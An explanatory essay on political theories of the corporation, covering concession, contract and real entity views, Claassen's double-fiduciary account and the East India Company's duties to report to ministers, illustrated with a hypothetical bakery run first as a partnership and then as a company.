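# Corporations as Private Governments and What They Owe the Public

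## Corporations, governments and the meaning of "private"

A business corporation is a legal entity, separate from its investors and managers, that owns property and makes contracts in its own name. A board runs it under a charter, a founding document that the state accepts. Most large firms take this form, and people usually place them in the "private sector", separate from ministries, courts and town councils. That habit owes much to the nineteenth century, when most countries began to let anyone found a corporation by completing some formalities. The form is much older. *Political theories of the business corporation* (Claassen, 2022) traces it from Roman law through the towns, monasteries, universities and guilds of the Middle Ages to the trading companies that governments chartered in the seventeenth century.

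According to several political theories, a corporation is more than the private property of its investors. Some are based on the state's role in creating corporations, and others on corporations' rule over their workers, their power over outsiders or the public tasks they take on. Each theory implies a view of what a corporation owes the public, and therefore of what it must tell the public. The theories differ in how they interpret a few legal features of corporations, which are easiest to see in comparison with the partnership, an older form of business.

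### One bakery, two legal forms

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each put £100,000 into a bakery. If they simply start trading together for profit, British law treats them as partners, and the *Partnership Act 1890* supplies most of the rules they have not agreed for themselves. If they file a charter and take shares instead, the bakery is a corporation (a "company" in British usage).

Suppose Ana decides to leave. If the bakery is a partnership with no fixed term, she can dissolve it by giving notice, unless the three have agreed otherwise. Under the *Partnership Act 1890*, the bakery's assets then go first to outside creditors, then to repaying the partners' loans, and then to repaying their capital. The partners divide whatever remains in the same proportions as they share profits. Ana gets her money, but Ben and Chloe may have to sell the ovens to pay her. If Ana were a shareholder instead,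 her £100,000 would belong to the corporation, and she could not take it out without the board's approval. This is called asset lock-in. She could still sell her shares to somebody else, and the bakery would keep its ovens.

Blair (2003), in *Locking in Capital*, argues that the corporation became popular with nineteenth-century business organisers because it let them lock in capital, committing money to an enterprise for good, although she grants that this sometimes led to abuses. *Why the Corporation Locks in Financial Capital but the Partnership Does Not* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) argues that partners keep a right to cash out, which shareholders lack, because without it a partner could deal only with the other partners, who might squeeze her out on bad terms, whereas a shareholder can sell to anyone. That reasoning suits a company on a stock exchange better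 than a bakery with three shareholders, where one may find no buyer except the other two.

Now suppose that Ana stays and Chloe goes bankrupt after a property deal unrelated to the bakery. If the bakery is a partnership, her bankruptcy dissolves it unless the partners have agreed otherwise, so a sound business may have to close. Even if Chloe isn't bankrupt, a lender with a court judgment against her can ask the court for a charge over her share of the firm and its profits. Ben and Ana may then pay off the lender or dissolve the firm. If the bakery is a corporation, Chloe's creditors can take her shares, but they can't seize the ovens or force the bakery to pay out her part of the ovens' value.

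Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, call this protection of a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors "entity shielding". Modern partnerships have weak entity shielding, which only gives the firm's own creditors priority over the partners' personal creditors. Corporations have strong entity shielding, which adds the rule that the firm cannot be forced to pay out an owner's stake. Nonprofit corporations and charitable trusts have complete entity shielding, which means the personal creditors of managers and beneficiaries have no claim on the organization's assets.

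In the last case, Ben knocks down a cyclist while driving on a delivery, and a court awards her £500,000 against the bakery, whose assets fetch £300,000. Each partner is liable for the whole of such a wrong, so the cyclist can demand the missing £200,000 from Ana, who was at home at the time. Ana's savings and house are at risk, and she must then recover what she can from the other two partners. Had the bakery been a corporation, Ana would have lost only the £100,000 she invested, a protection called limited liability. It would not necessarily protect Ben, since he was driving. Under the *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, the small American state where many large companies incorporate, shareholders do not normally answer for the corporation's debts, but they can still be liable for their own conduct.

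All three outcomes depend on legal personality, the bakery's capacity to hold rights and duties apart from the people in it. In Delaware, a corporation gains this capacity on the day its founders file the charter. Under the Delaware Code, it can then own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and it exists indefinitely unless its charter sets an end date. As Claassen points out, the corporation owns the assets and the shareholders own their shares, which entitle them to a dividend only when the board decides to pay one. It is therefore imprecise to say, as people often do, that shareholders own the company. They still have a good deal of indirect control, because they elect the board and can threaten to sell their shares.

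The contrast with partnerships is less sharp today than the bakery suggests, because legislators have in effect given partnerships the corporation's features one at a time. The 1890 Act itself recognised a Scottish partnership as a legal person distinct from its partners. Under the Delaware Code's *Delaware Revised Uniform Partnership Act*, a partnership is a separate legal entity unless its founding papers provide otherwise. FindLaw's *Partner's economic interest subject to charging order* reproduces another Delaware rule, which bars partners' personal creditors from reaching partnership property.

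### Which features need the law

Hansmann and colleagues explain, feature by feature, whether Ana, Ben and Chloe could have obtained the same protections by contract, without a statute. The answer matters later because some theories of the corporation rely heavily on what private agreement can and cannot do.

Entity shielding is the hardest to build. Each of the three owners would have to persuade every personal lender, from the mortgage bank to the card company, to waive any claim on the bakery. Each waiver makes the bakery safer to lend to, which benefits all three, but it also makes the individual owner riskier to lend to, and that owner alone pays the higher interest. So Chloe has a reason to leave the waiver out of her next loan without telling Ana and Ben, who have no practical way to check. With thousands of shareholders who buy and sell every day, nobody could make sure they all obtained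 the waivers. Only a general rule that binds personal creditors without their consent solves the problem.

Limited liability is easier to create by contract. The bakery can write into its contracts with the flour mill and the bank that they can collect only from the bakery's assets. The owners share both the cost of that clause, which is more expensive credit, and its benefit, so none of them gains much by cheating. Many English joint stock companies did this before the law gave them limited liability by default, and put the word "limited" in their names and letterheads as a warning. This doesn't work for the cyclist, who never signed a contract. Limited liability towards accident victims has to come from the law, and Hansmann and colleagues doubt that it is efficient.

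Lock-in is an intermediate case. Partners have long promised one another not to withdraw before an agreed date, and courts have enforced such promises. But judges have sometimes been reluctant to enforce promises without an end date, and damages may be too small to deter a partner who wants to leave. A promise among partners also does not bind their personal creditors.

Hansmann and colleagues therefore see entity shielding as the core of the business firm. They argue that firms can prosper without limited liability, but that almost no significant modern enterprises lack entity shielding.

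### The power to make rules

The political theorist David Ciepley, whose work Claassen draws on, describes the corporation by three primary rights that extend beyond money and creditors: the right to act as one legal person, to have a central management, and to make rules within its jurisdiction, which covers the people and property that belong to it.

Corporations are managed centrally, unlike partnerships. Under the 1890 Act, every partner may take part in running the business and can commit the firm to an ordinary contract, though changing the nature of the business requires every partner's consent. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation's board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or charter provides otherwise. As a shareholder, Ana cannot order flour on the bakery's account.

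A corporation uses its right to make rules when it adopts bylaws, the standing rules under its charter. In Delaware, bylaws may cover the rights and powers of shareholders, directors, officers and employees, as long as they do not conflict with the law or the charter. Voting shareholders can adopt and change the bylaws, and so can directors if the charter gives them that power. Being an employee does not by default give someone a vote on them. Managers give day-to-day instructions, and a worker who does not follow those instructions may lose their job.

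### Government, state and "private"

In ordinary speech, "the government" means the people who run the state. Political theorists often use the word more widely, for any body that has authority to give orders in some area of life and can back them with sanctions. An abbot governs a monastery in this sense, and a university governs its students when it sets examination rules and expels those who cheat. The state differs from other governments because it claims the final say over a territory and over the use of force there, and it sets the limits within which the others act. A bakery can tell an assistant to start at four in the morning and dismiss him if he doesn't, but it cannot put him in prison. Calling a body a government in this wide sense is not in itself a criticism, since some govern well and with the willing agreement of everyone concerned.

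Ciepley (2013), in *Beyond Public and Private*, applies the wide sense to corporations and calls them "franchise governments". Ciepley argues that they belong in a category of their own, neither simply public nor simply private, because the state grants them their legal personality and internal authority while private people organise and finance them.

"Private" can mean that the state does not own or run something, or that something is nobody else's business, as a diary is. A village cricket club that shows its accounts to every member is privately owned but open with the people it governs. An absolute king runs a state and may still regard his reasons as no concern of his subjects. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the second meaning when she writes of "private government", a government that treats its orders and its reasons for them as none of its subjects' business.

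### Legitimacy and accountability

Power is legitimate when someone rightfully holds and exercises it, so it can be effective and legal without being legitimate. For example, a father might referee his daughter's football match under league rules that allow it, and the players might obey him. The other team's parents could still object that a player's father should not have this power over the game. If he then ignored a clear penalty against his daughter's team, they could also object to how he used it.

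Claassen ties a corporation's legitimacy to whether society accepts its purpose and its allocation of control as legitimate. But a society may accept an arrangement out of habit or ignorance, so the fact that most people put up with it does not refute a critic who calls it illegitimate.

A power-holder is accountable to someone when it must explain its conduct to them and they can judge the explanation and impose consequences. In the bakery partnership, for example, Ana suspects that Ben has been selling wedding cakes on the side. Under the *Partnership Act 1890* she may inspect and copy the firm's books, and Ben owes her true accounts and full information on everything that affects the partnership. If he has run a competing trade without his partners' consent, he must hand the profits to the firm, and for serious or persistent misconduct Ana can ask a court to dissolve the partnership. Ben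 does not owe an honest reply to a customer who asks about his side sales, and if she is unhappy with his answer, she can only shop elsewhere.

### Three questions about corporate power

Suppose the bakery, now a corporation, has grown to forty shops, and its board closes the only one in a small town. Claassen separates three questions that people tend to treat as one when they argue about such a decision.

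One question about corporate power is what kind of thing a corporation is and where it gets its ability to act as a single owner and employer. Claassen calls this the ontological question. In concession theory, the state grants this power; in contract theory, it arises from agreements among private parties; and in real entity theory, it belongs to a group that existed before the law recognised it.

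Another question, the normative one, is what purpose the corporation should use its power for. The board may have closed the shop to raise profits, and it matters whether profit is the proper aim, a means to some wider benefit, or one aim among several.

The governance question is who should control a corporation's power. People disagree about how tightly to control the board, since a board under tight control cannot easily balance competing interests, while one with more freedom may serve itself. They also disagree about whether shareholders alone should have this control or whether workers, customers and others should share it. Besides votes, Claassen counts rights to information, participation and deliberation among the rights by which a group can control a board.

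Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, someone may think that the state creates corporations and also that corporations serve the public best by pursuing profit under their shareholders' control.

Outsiders need disclosure to know what powers a corporation holds and on what terms, and to compare its conduct with its purpose. Whoever is meant to control the corporation can do little without knowing what it has done. A disclosure duty is an obligation to give specified information to a specified audience at a specified time, so a duty to tell a regulator something in confidence differs from a duty to publish it. Disclosure is a pressing question for frontier AI firms, the companies that develop artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability.

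## The corporation as a creation of the state

Concession theory is the view that corporations exist by grant of the state and therefore owe the public something in return. Lawyers mostly took it for granted until the nineteenth century, when governments stopped examining the purpose of each new corporation. It later had so few defenders that, according to Hardman (2024), in *The Making of Corporate Legal Concession Theory*, it became a straw man for other theorists to knock down. Its best-known recent defender is Ciepley, whose article of 2013 contains an argument with roughly these steps:

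1. Corporations have powers like those of governments.
2. Private people cannot create all of these powers by making contracts with one another.
3. A corporation's managers get their authority from the charter, and so from the state. They do not get it from the shareholders.
4. Corporations are therefore "franchise governments", which govern under a licence from the state much as a restaurant owner may trade under a licence from a chain.
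5. Whoever accepts such a licence owes the public a benefit in return.

The fifth step is a moral claim, and someone could accept the other four and still reject it.

### Powers like a government's

Ciepley (2019), in *Wayward Leviathans*, calls the corporation a "replicant" of the state because, like the state, it has legal personality and makes rules for the people under it. Monasteries follow the Rule of St Benedict, towns have ordinances, and businesses have bylaws and work rules. The likeness arose because the privileges of incorporation first served towns and other nonprofit bodies, and businesses took them over later.

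But partnerships can look like governments too. The partners who directly own a large law firm, for example, set the clerks' hours, forbid them to work for rivals and dismiss anyone who disobeys. In *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, Ciepley traces the partners' right to do this to property and contract. The partners own the office, so they can keep people out of it, and they let a clerk in only if he signs an employment contract. The directors of a corporation give the same orders in a building that neither they nor the shareholders own. Ciepley's argument therefore depends more on where a corporation's power comes from than on what it does to its workers.

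### The friends' library

Ciepley holds that private contracts cannot do everything a charter does. Suppose ten friends pool their books to form a small library. They can sign an agreement that settles the opening hours, the fines and who chooses new novels. They can even promise one another not to take back the books they contributed for five years.

Ten friends who share a library under a signed agreement can run into trouble with people who never signed it. One friend runs up debts, and her credit card company tries to seize her share of the books. Another dies, and his nephew inherits a share without having agreed to the terms. A retired teacher would like to leave the library her own collection, but it has no legal existence apart from the ten friends, who may die before she does. When a borrower refuses to return an atlas, it is unclear which of the friends should sue him.

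If the friends obtain a charter, the library itself owns the books. The credit card company and the nephew have no claim on them, the teacher can name the library in her will, and the library can sue for its atlas. The friends needed an owner that was separate from any of them and would not die. They could not create one through promises to one another, because a promise binds only the people who make it.

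Contract theorists see the charter more as a convenience. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a "nexus of contracts", a central party with which investors, workers, suppliers and customers each make separate deals. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared corporate law to a set of standard terms, like a printed lease, that are roughly what investors and managers would have agreed on if they had had time to bargain. On this view, the friends could have reached the same result without a charter, but with more work, for example by giving the books to a trustee who would own and manage them under a written deed.

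English businesses tried something like this with deed-of-settlement companies, which used private documents to copy the features of chartered corporations. Hardman, reviewing a history of the company by the legal scholar Susan Watson, reports her finding that these businesses could not achieve all of those features by private arrangement. Ciepley also denies that a trust can fully replace the corporate entity. In any case, a trust also relies on the state. Unlike a contract, it can protect the books from the trustee's own creditors, but only because courts enforce it against people who never agreed to it.

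Both sides are right about some of the corporation's features. As Hansmann and colleagues showed, a business can obtain limited liability towards its lenders by contract, but in practice it cannot shield its assets from all its owners' personal creditors without help from the law. Easterbrook and Fischel's comparison to a printed lease therefore works well for limited liability but poorly for asset shielding. Asset shielding is enough to support Ciepley's argument, which requires only one essential feature that contract cannot supply.

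It is less clear how much this proves. Suppose Ana from the bakery mortgages her house and sells it without paying off the loan. The bank can enforce its mortgage against the buyer, even though the buyer never dealt with the bank. Ana and the bank could not have arranged that by contract alone either, yet few people think that everyone with a mortgage owes the public a special benefit. Claassen notes that one can accept that the state has to create the corporation's legal features and still regard them as a ready-made framework for private purposes.

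In Hardman's account of Watson's history, a company combines a legal shell, which the state provides, with a fund of money and other assets, which private people provide. Either can exist alone. A lawyer can register a company that never does anything, and a group of investors can run a business through a partnership. Watson stops short of endorsing concession theory, but Hardman thinks her findings give the state more reason to intervene in what companies do. Those findings also limit what the state can take credit for, since it did not supply the assets or do the work.

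### Where the board gets its authority

According to Ciepley, the charter creates the board, and the board starts to run the firm before it has issued any shares. The board's authority therefore cannot come from the shareholders, though many people assume that it acts on their behalf, as an estate agent acts on behalf of a homeowner. Suppose the state accepts the bakery's charter on Monday, with Ana as the first director. On Tuesday she signs the lease for the shop in the bakery's name, and on Friday the board issues shares to Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana had the authority to sign the lease before there were any shareholders to give it to her.

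A contract theorist may call this a formality, because Ana, Ben and Chloe wrote the charter together, agreed that Ana should be the director, and elect the board from Friday onwards. But electing people is different from employing them as agents. In *Wayward Leviathans*, Ciepley points out that shareholders cannot overrule the board's decisions or sue it for ignoring their instructions, as someone who hired an agent could. They are more like voters, who choose a member of parliament but do not create the powers of parliament. The comparison supports Ciepley's view of where the board's authority comes from, but it gives him little help on whom the board should serve, because most people think members of parliament should serve those who elect them.

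Contract theorists have a better argument for shareholder control that does not depend on shareholders owning the firm's assets. Suppose the bakery takes in £1,000,000 a year and has promised £900,000 of it to its staff, the flour mill, the landlord and the bank. The remaining £100,000 is the residual, and the shareholders are called "residual claimants" because they are entitled to it. If Ana wastes £20,000 on a bad oven, everyone with a fixed claim still gets paid, and the shareholders bear the whole loss. They therefore have the best reason to watch her. They also have the least protection, because nobody has promised them a fixed sum.

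*Legitimating Corporate Power*, an article on whether companies should serve shareholders or other groups as well, describes the case for shareholders that economists at the University of Chicago developed. They argue that directors owe shareholders a fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally and carefully for their benefit, because the contract with shareholders spells out less than the contracts with workers, suppliers and lenders. The aim is to get the most out of society's limited resources. Jensen therefore wanted firms to maximise the total market value of their shares, debts and other financial claims, and saw shareholder control as a means to that end.

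Ciepley objects that the law gives the residual to the corporation until the board chooses to pay a dividend, and Apple's shareholders waited a long time for one. This describes the law correctly, but most of the economic argument still holds. If the bakery keeps the £100,000 and invests it well, its shares become more valuable, so the shareholders gain or lose from Ana's decisions whether or not it pays a dividend.

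A more damaging objection is that other people may be residual claimants too. A baker who has spent ten years learning to run machines that no other firm uses will lose a lot if the bakery fails, and his contract does not insure him against that. Claassen cites theorists who keep the contract theorists' view of the firm but use this kind of reasoning to argue that workers should share control.

Ciepley also attacks the results of shareholder control. By his figures from 2019, the average investor held American shares for about six years in the post-war decades and about four months in recent times. Over the preceding fifteen years, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had spent on average more than 90% of their earnings on dividends and share buybacks. Otherwise similar firms outside the stock market spent three to four times as much on research and development.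 However, those firms also have shareholders, so the comparison is evidence against control by impatient traders but does not show that shareholder control itself is harmful.

The residual-claimant argument is about who should control a corporation, while Ciepley's third premise is about where the board's authority comes from. Someone could consistently believe that the state creates the board's powers and is right to let shareholders choose who exercises them.

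### Groups that exist before the law recognises them

Real entity theorists, unlike Ciepley, think a corporation exists before the law recognises it. Around the end of the nineteenth century, Otto Gierke in Germany and Frederic Maitland in England argued that a corporation is a group with a life of its own, which the law does not create. Claassen explains that Gierke had medieval Germany in mind, a "community of communities" in which guilds, monastic orders, cities and universities largely ran their own affairs. Rulers either gave these bodies no formal approval or confirmed ones that already existed.

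The friends' library fits this picture quite well. Suppose the friends have met every Thursday for ten years and have a name, a chairwoman, rules and a shared idea of what the library is for. The charter lets them own books as a corporation, but they were already a group before the state accepted it. According to real entity theory, the board should serve the purpose the group wrote into its charter, not act as an agent of the state or the shareholders.

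Singer, a political theorist, has a modern version of the theory. In Claassen's summary, he thinks long-term relationships hold a firm together, and that people in them come to share norms and invest something of themselves. Training an apprentice requires this kind of relationship, unlike buying a sack of flour from a stranger. A group of people can build such relationships before anyone files a charter.

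Concession theorists can accept nearly all of that, because their claim is about where legal powers come from. Meeting every Thursday for ten years did not protect the group's books from the nephew. Many corporations also did not grow out of an existing group, such as the shell company that a lawyer registers in an afternoon. Hardman argues that a working company is both a real entity and a creation of the state.

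The objection still raises a worry about freedom. If every incorporated group is a franchise of the state, a government might feel entitled to tell a church what to preach because the church holds its building through a corporation. Claassen cites the legal scholar Eric Orts, who complains that businesses are no more an extension of the state than sports clubs, churches or universities are. The worry is serious for a church, whose members shared convictions before it had a charter, but weaker for a supermarket chain whose investors do not know who its chairman is.

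### A privilege open to everyone

In early America, anyone who wanted to form a corporation had to ask a legislature for a charter. Legislatures normally agreed only if the business had a clear public use, such as building a bridge, and the corporation had to keep to the purpose stated in its charter. Lamoreaux and Novak's *Introduction*, an opening chapter on the history of corporations in America, traces the early distrust of corporations to monarchs' and legislatures' habit of giving charters to political favourites.

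General incorporation laws let anyone who met the standard conditions and paid a fee get a charter from an official, without needing favours. Ciepley reports that followers of President Andrew Jackson promoted these laws as a way to fight corruption and provide equal opportunity. The shift from special charters to general laws took about a century, according to *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*. Charters also became less specific, and founders today almost always give the corporation's purpose as any lawful activity.

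Ciepley describes an 1892 case that shows how far judges had moved from the older doctrine, under which a company that was doing what its charter required would have had no reason to close. The Belle Isle Ice Company in Michigan was chartered to supply ice and still did, but it only broke even, and some of its shareholders sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the ultimate object of an ordinary trading corporation was to make money for its shareholders, and it ordered the company to close and divide the proceeds.

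This led to the standard objection to concession theory. A concession is ordinarily something that one person gets and another does not, such as the only licence to sell ice cream on a beach. If everybody can have a licence, it is hard to see what privilege the state has conceded.

Ciepley answers by comparing incorporation to public schools and universal health care, which are open to all but still depend on government. In *How America's Corporations Lost Their Public Purpose*, a later version of the same essay, he adds that incorporation has become a routine formality but remains an act of the sovereign. It also remains a privilege, even though every founder can have it. As Claassen puts the concession theorists' case, a corporation still has a legal advantage over the workers and consumers it deals with.

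The comparison with schools shows that corporations still depend on the state, but not that they are in its debt. A mother who sends her daughter to a state school owes the government no special favour. Ciepley (2019), in *Can Corporations Be Held to the Public Interest*, defends the debt by treating public benefits as "consideration" for public privileges, which in contract law means what one side gives in exchange for what it gets. The old charters made this exchange openly, and a company that failed to build the bridge it had promised lost its charter. Today the state requires only that founders pay a fee and taxes and obey the law when it accepts their incorporation papers.

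In the same article, as quoted by Claassen, Ciepley calls business incorporation "a state program for economic growth". The growth the state now gets gives the modern corporation a public purpose again, but not a very demanding one. If growth is all the state wants, a profitable bakery already provides it, and concession theory requires nothing that the economist Milton Friedman would have refused. Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits.

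To ask for more, concession theorists have to look at what the profits cost other people. Suppose a chemical company earns £10 million a year and its waste destroys £15 million worth of fish. It has made money but left the country poorer, so it has failed by the growth programme's own standard. This is a good argument, but it would apply equally if a partnership owned the chemical works.

Ciepley also raises a practical objection to his own side's position. If one government wrote strict public purposes into its charters, companies could incorporate elsewhere, and trade agreements would still let them do business in that country. He concludes that charters cannot work as a regulatory device while those agreements last. This poses a difficulty for plans such as US senator Elizabeth Warren's. As Claassen describes it, her proposal would have required federal charters, attached public conditions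 to them and revoked them from companies that did not comply. Ciepley has more hope for changing who controls the board. He has suggested giving workers board seats and putting companies under the control of charitable foundations.

### Singer's objection

In a 2019 article, Abraham Singer rebuilds concession theory in three steps. He argues that corporations have a "governmental provenance", meaning that they owe their existence to the state. This provenance subjects them to a distinctive morality that is more demanding than the morality of ordinary business. The government may therefore act to hold corporations to that morality.

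Singer grants that corporations owe their existence to the state but denies that this subjects them to a distinctive morality. *Wealth creation without domination* (Claassen 2022) reports Singer's argument that markets depend on government just as much as corporations do. When Ana, Ben and Chloe ran the bakery as a partnership, they relied on the courts to enforce their contract with the flour mill, on property law to establish who owned the ovens and on the police to remove a burglar. If dependence on the state created special duties, everyone in the market would have them. Singer concludes that the same public morality should apply to all market actors, whether or not they have a charter.

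He also thinks concession theory is dangerous because insisting that corporations are public implies that the rest of the market is private, which lets a powerful business escape criticism by not incorporating. In his view, regulation is justified by the power a business has over other people and how it uses that power. Claassen adds that the state may step in against a domineering father or a bullying charity, and nobody first asks whether the state created them.

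A concession theorist might reply that some kinds of dependence are greater than others. A court that enforces the flour contract holds two parties to what they promised, while a state that grants limited liability takes something away from an injured cyclist who promised nothing. This difference is real, but it is a difference between particular legal rules, some of which impose more on outsiders than others, and it doesn't neatly separate corporations from everything else. Property law also binds strangers, since a trespasser has to leave the shop without ever having agreed to its boundaries.

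### The market as a concession

Claassen accepts Singer's point that the whole market depends on government but draws the opposite conclusion. If every firm operates by permission of the state, concession theory should apply to every firm.

Most regulation of business resembles a speed limit, which applies to all drivers wherever they are going, and the fact that firms can harm people is reason enough for it. A city bus driver must obey the speed limit too, but she must also go where the city sends her. Claassen, borrowing a distinction from the legal scholar Stephen Bottomley, argues that to show a firm must itself pursue a public purpose, one must also show that someone assigned it that purpose.

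In his view, the state protects the rights to own property, make contracts, invest and keep the returns, and in business it does so because competition makes society wealthier. Competing firms have to produce what people want at a reasonable price, and they create wealth when what they produce is worth more than what they used up in producing it. Ana may open a bakery just to make money, but the state lets her and everyone else run businesses because of the wealth that results.

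Two areas of law fit this account. A firm may pay its profits to its investors, but a nonprofit may not pay its surplus to its donors, which suggests that lawmakers want firms to pursue profit. Competition law also forbids bakeries to agree on the price of bread but normally lets charities coordinate their work freely. Claassen therefore puts firms in a separate category between government agencies, which have specific public tasks, and private persons and clubs, which may choose their own ends.

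Claassen then applies this to corporations, describing directors as fiduciaries of society. A doctor must put her patient's interests first because she has power over the patient, who cannot easily check her work. Directors have similar power over what the state has entrusted to them. Claassen calls society, which the state represents, the "ultimate beneficiary" of their duty to create wealth, and shareholders only the "proximate beneficiary". The state lets shareholders elect directors and receive dividends because their wish for a return pushes directors to run a productive business. In his theory, the residual-claimant argument is thus a reason for the state to delegate its role to shareholders, and the state can also arrange that delegation differently.

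This matters because shareholders are poor guardians of Claassen's second duty, which is not to dominate others. He defines domination as a seriously unequal relation of power. If a corporation is the only large employer in a valley, a worker there may formally agree to a pay cut that he could not afford to refuse. Claassen finds such imbalances in corporations' dealings with workers, with customers and suppliers, and with politicians. His theory is called "double-fiduciary" because directors owe society both duties. The state authorised corporations to create wealth only without domination, so a board that makes a fortune by dominating a valley has not fulfilled even part of its job.

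Someone has to judge whether a board has kept such an open-ended duty. Claassen considers giving workers or other affected groups a share of control, and he has proposed an evaluation using panels of citizens. In either case, the people who judge would act on behalf of society. This distinguishes him from stakeholder theorists, who think a company owes duties directly to the groups it affects.

Claassen answers two objections to his theory. The first is that it is too mild, because it keeps wealth creation as a corporation's main task while economic production is damaging the climate. He replies that lawmakers could count social and environmental effects as part of the value corporations should create. The second is that a state with this much authority over business would dominate everybody. He answers that citizens, unions, the press, universities and independent courts should keep the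 state in check, and that people should not rely on rich companies to do it.

A further difficulty concerns firms with modest ambitions. Suppose Ana is happy to close at noon, pay her staff well above the going rate and break even. If she has a duty to create wealth, she seems to be a negligent public servant. Claassen partly accepts this, since he thinks business decisions are not personal in the way hobbies are, though he allows firms some leeway. In practice competitors will usually discipline Ana before any official needs to, but it is still strange to say that she has let the public down.

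The other difficulty is that he deliberately leaves open how lopsided a relation must be to count as domination, and how much wealth a society should give up to avoid it. A board could close a plant and cite its duty to create wealth, or keep it open and cite its duty not to dominate the town. Until someone settles these questions, a panel of citizens would have trouble faulting either decision.

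### Executives as holders of public authority

In *Public Capitalism*, the philosopher Christopher McMahon (2012) argues that senior executives of large companies help to shape the life of a whole society. When a car maker's chief executive decides where to build a factory, for example, she affects a region's housing, schools and traffic about as much as a minister might. McMahon calls this social authority, and argues that people can accept it as legitimate only if they understand it as a form of political authority, which executives exercise together with governments.

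According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on the book, the head of Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, commanded 123,000 employees at the time, and the head of Starbucks commanded 149,000. The reviewer remarks that most people feel this kind of authority more keenly than that of even the most powerful officials.

Claassen counts McMahon among the concession theorists, but McMahon's argument gives more weight to what executives do than to their company's legal incorporation. If the argument is right, an executive who asks only what will raise profits has misunderstood her position, as would a minister who ran her department for its fees. A sceptic could reply that voters can remove a minister's government, and that calling an executive a holder of public authority may flatter her without making her easier to remove. It is also unsettled how closely governments would have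 to supervise such authority. Claassen describes McMahon's model as integrating the corporation into a structure of public control, and adds that nobody has worked out what this would mean today.

### Two equally powerful firms

Two hypothetical supermarket groups, Dale and Moor, each employ 50,000 people and run the only supermarket in dozens of small towns. Dale is a corporation, while Moor is a partnership whose partners own its shops and are personally liable for its debts. Each group closes a shop in one of these towns, dismisses the staff and leaves residents forty minutes from the nearest fresh vegetables.

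If duties to the public came only from a charter, Dale would owe its town something beyond obedience to the law, but Moor would not. The cashiers who lost their jobs at Moor could fairly ask what difference it made to them that their employer had never incorporated. Even more oddly, Ana's bakery, which has a charter and three employees, would have public duties that Moor, with 50,000 employees, lacked.

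The other theories treat Dale and Moor alike, for different reasons. A contract theorist would say that both groups must keep their contracts and obey the law, and that the government should deal with any harm to the towns. A real entity theorist would ask what purpose each group had set itself. Singer would hold both to the same standard because they have the same power, and McMahon's argument applies to whoever runs them. Claassen's theory also gives both the duties to create wealth and not to dominate. He allows that the state may watch Dale more closely, as an army holds its elite troops more strictly to a duty that all soldiers share.

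A defender of Ciepley could object that no business like Moor exists. Claassen quotes the lawyer Jean-Philippe Robé, who says that individuals never hold a large business directly, even when billionaires control it, because there are always corporate structures in between. This is unsurprising, since Moor would have to survive the deaths, quarrels and bankruptcies of its partners for decades, and its partners would have to risk their homes on the conduct of 50,000 employees. So the charter helps explain how businesses become as powerful as Dale, and a government that wants to limit such power has good reason to look at the rules of incorporation. But how Dale became powerful is a separate question from why its power is a problem, and Singer is right that Moor's power would be a problem too.

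The charter does make a moral difference in one kind of case, when a group injures outsiders and cannot pay the full damages. Suppose a refrigerant leak at each group's warehouse injures people living nearby. Each group owes £2 billion in damages and has assets worth £1 billion. Moor's partners owe the missing £1 billion personally, but the state has protected Dale's shareholders from that liability, so the people injured at Dale bear the loss. That protection gives the state grounds to ask something of Dale that it need not ask of Moor, such as more insurance or an early warning to the neighbours about what the warehouse contains.

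## Chartered companies and the state's right to inspect them

If a charter entitles the state to ask something of a corporation, it should start with information, because officials cannot tell from outside whether a company has kept within its powers. The English East India Company, an extreme case, was a business that paid dividends to shareholders and also ruled a large part of India for about a century.

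### A trading company that became a ruler

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600. In the interview *Government by Corporation* (Paget-Clarke, 2020), Ciepley explains that it began as a guild whose members each had the right to trade with Asia and formed temporary partnerships to pay for voyages. In 1657 it copied its Dutch rival and became a single company with permanent capital. The guild members became outside shareholders but kept their votes, so they chose the management. In a medieval town or university, the people who elected the head were usually also under his authority, but the Company's voters were investors, mostly in England, while more and more of the people under its authority were in Asia.

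The Crown gave the East India Company its governing powers in stages. In a 1788 speech printed in *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy* (Keith, 1922), the politician Edmund Burke listed them: discipline on its ships, martial law, civil and some criminal jurisdiction over its own people, and finally the power to make war and peace. By Burke's account, the Company had all of these by about the end of Charles II's reign in 1685.

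For decades the East India Company used its powers on a small scale. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, which made it the dominant power in Bengal, its army had about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 Indian soldiers and eight cannon. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. By the early nineteenth century its army had grown to around 200,000. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*, Burke put the population under the Company and its dependent princes at about thirty million, more than four times that of Great Britain.

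From 1767 Parliament required the Company to pay the British state £400,000 a year for permission to keep its Indian territories, which Keith describes as tacit connivance at misgovernment. The arrangement gave ministers a reason to want the Company's revenue figures, but also a reason not to ask too closely how its agents raised the money. The famine of 1770 killed a third of Bengal's people by Keith's account, though some later historians think that figure too high. Afterwards the directors had to ask for relief from the payment.

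### What the directors had to tell ministers

In 1772 the East India Company ran short of cash and asked the government for a loan. The House of Commons appointed a Committee of Secrecy to inspect the Company's books and report back. This was a single investigation into things that had already gone wrong, but the Regulating Act of 1773 made reporting routine.

Under that Act, the governor-general in Calcutta had to keep the directors in London informed of everything that concerned the Company's government, revenues or trade. When a letter arrived, the directors had fourteen days to copy any passages about revenue for the Treasury and any about civil or military affairs for a secretary of state. At least two directors had to sign each copy. The draft in Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* would also have made a Company officer swear before a justice of the peace that the copies were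 accurate, but Parliament left that clause out of the final Act.

This system had two weaknesses. The directors decided which passages were relevant, and ministers could not easily check what the directors had left out. News also reached ministers late. A letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach London, so a war could be over before the secretary of state read that it had begun.

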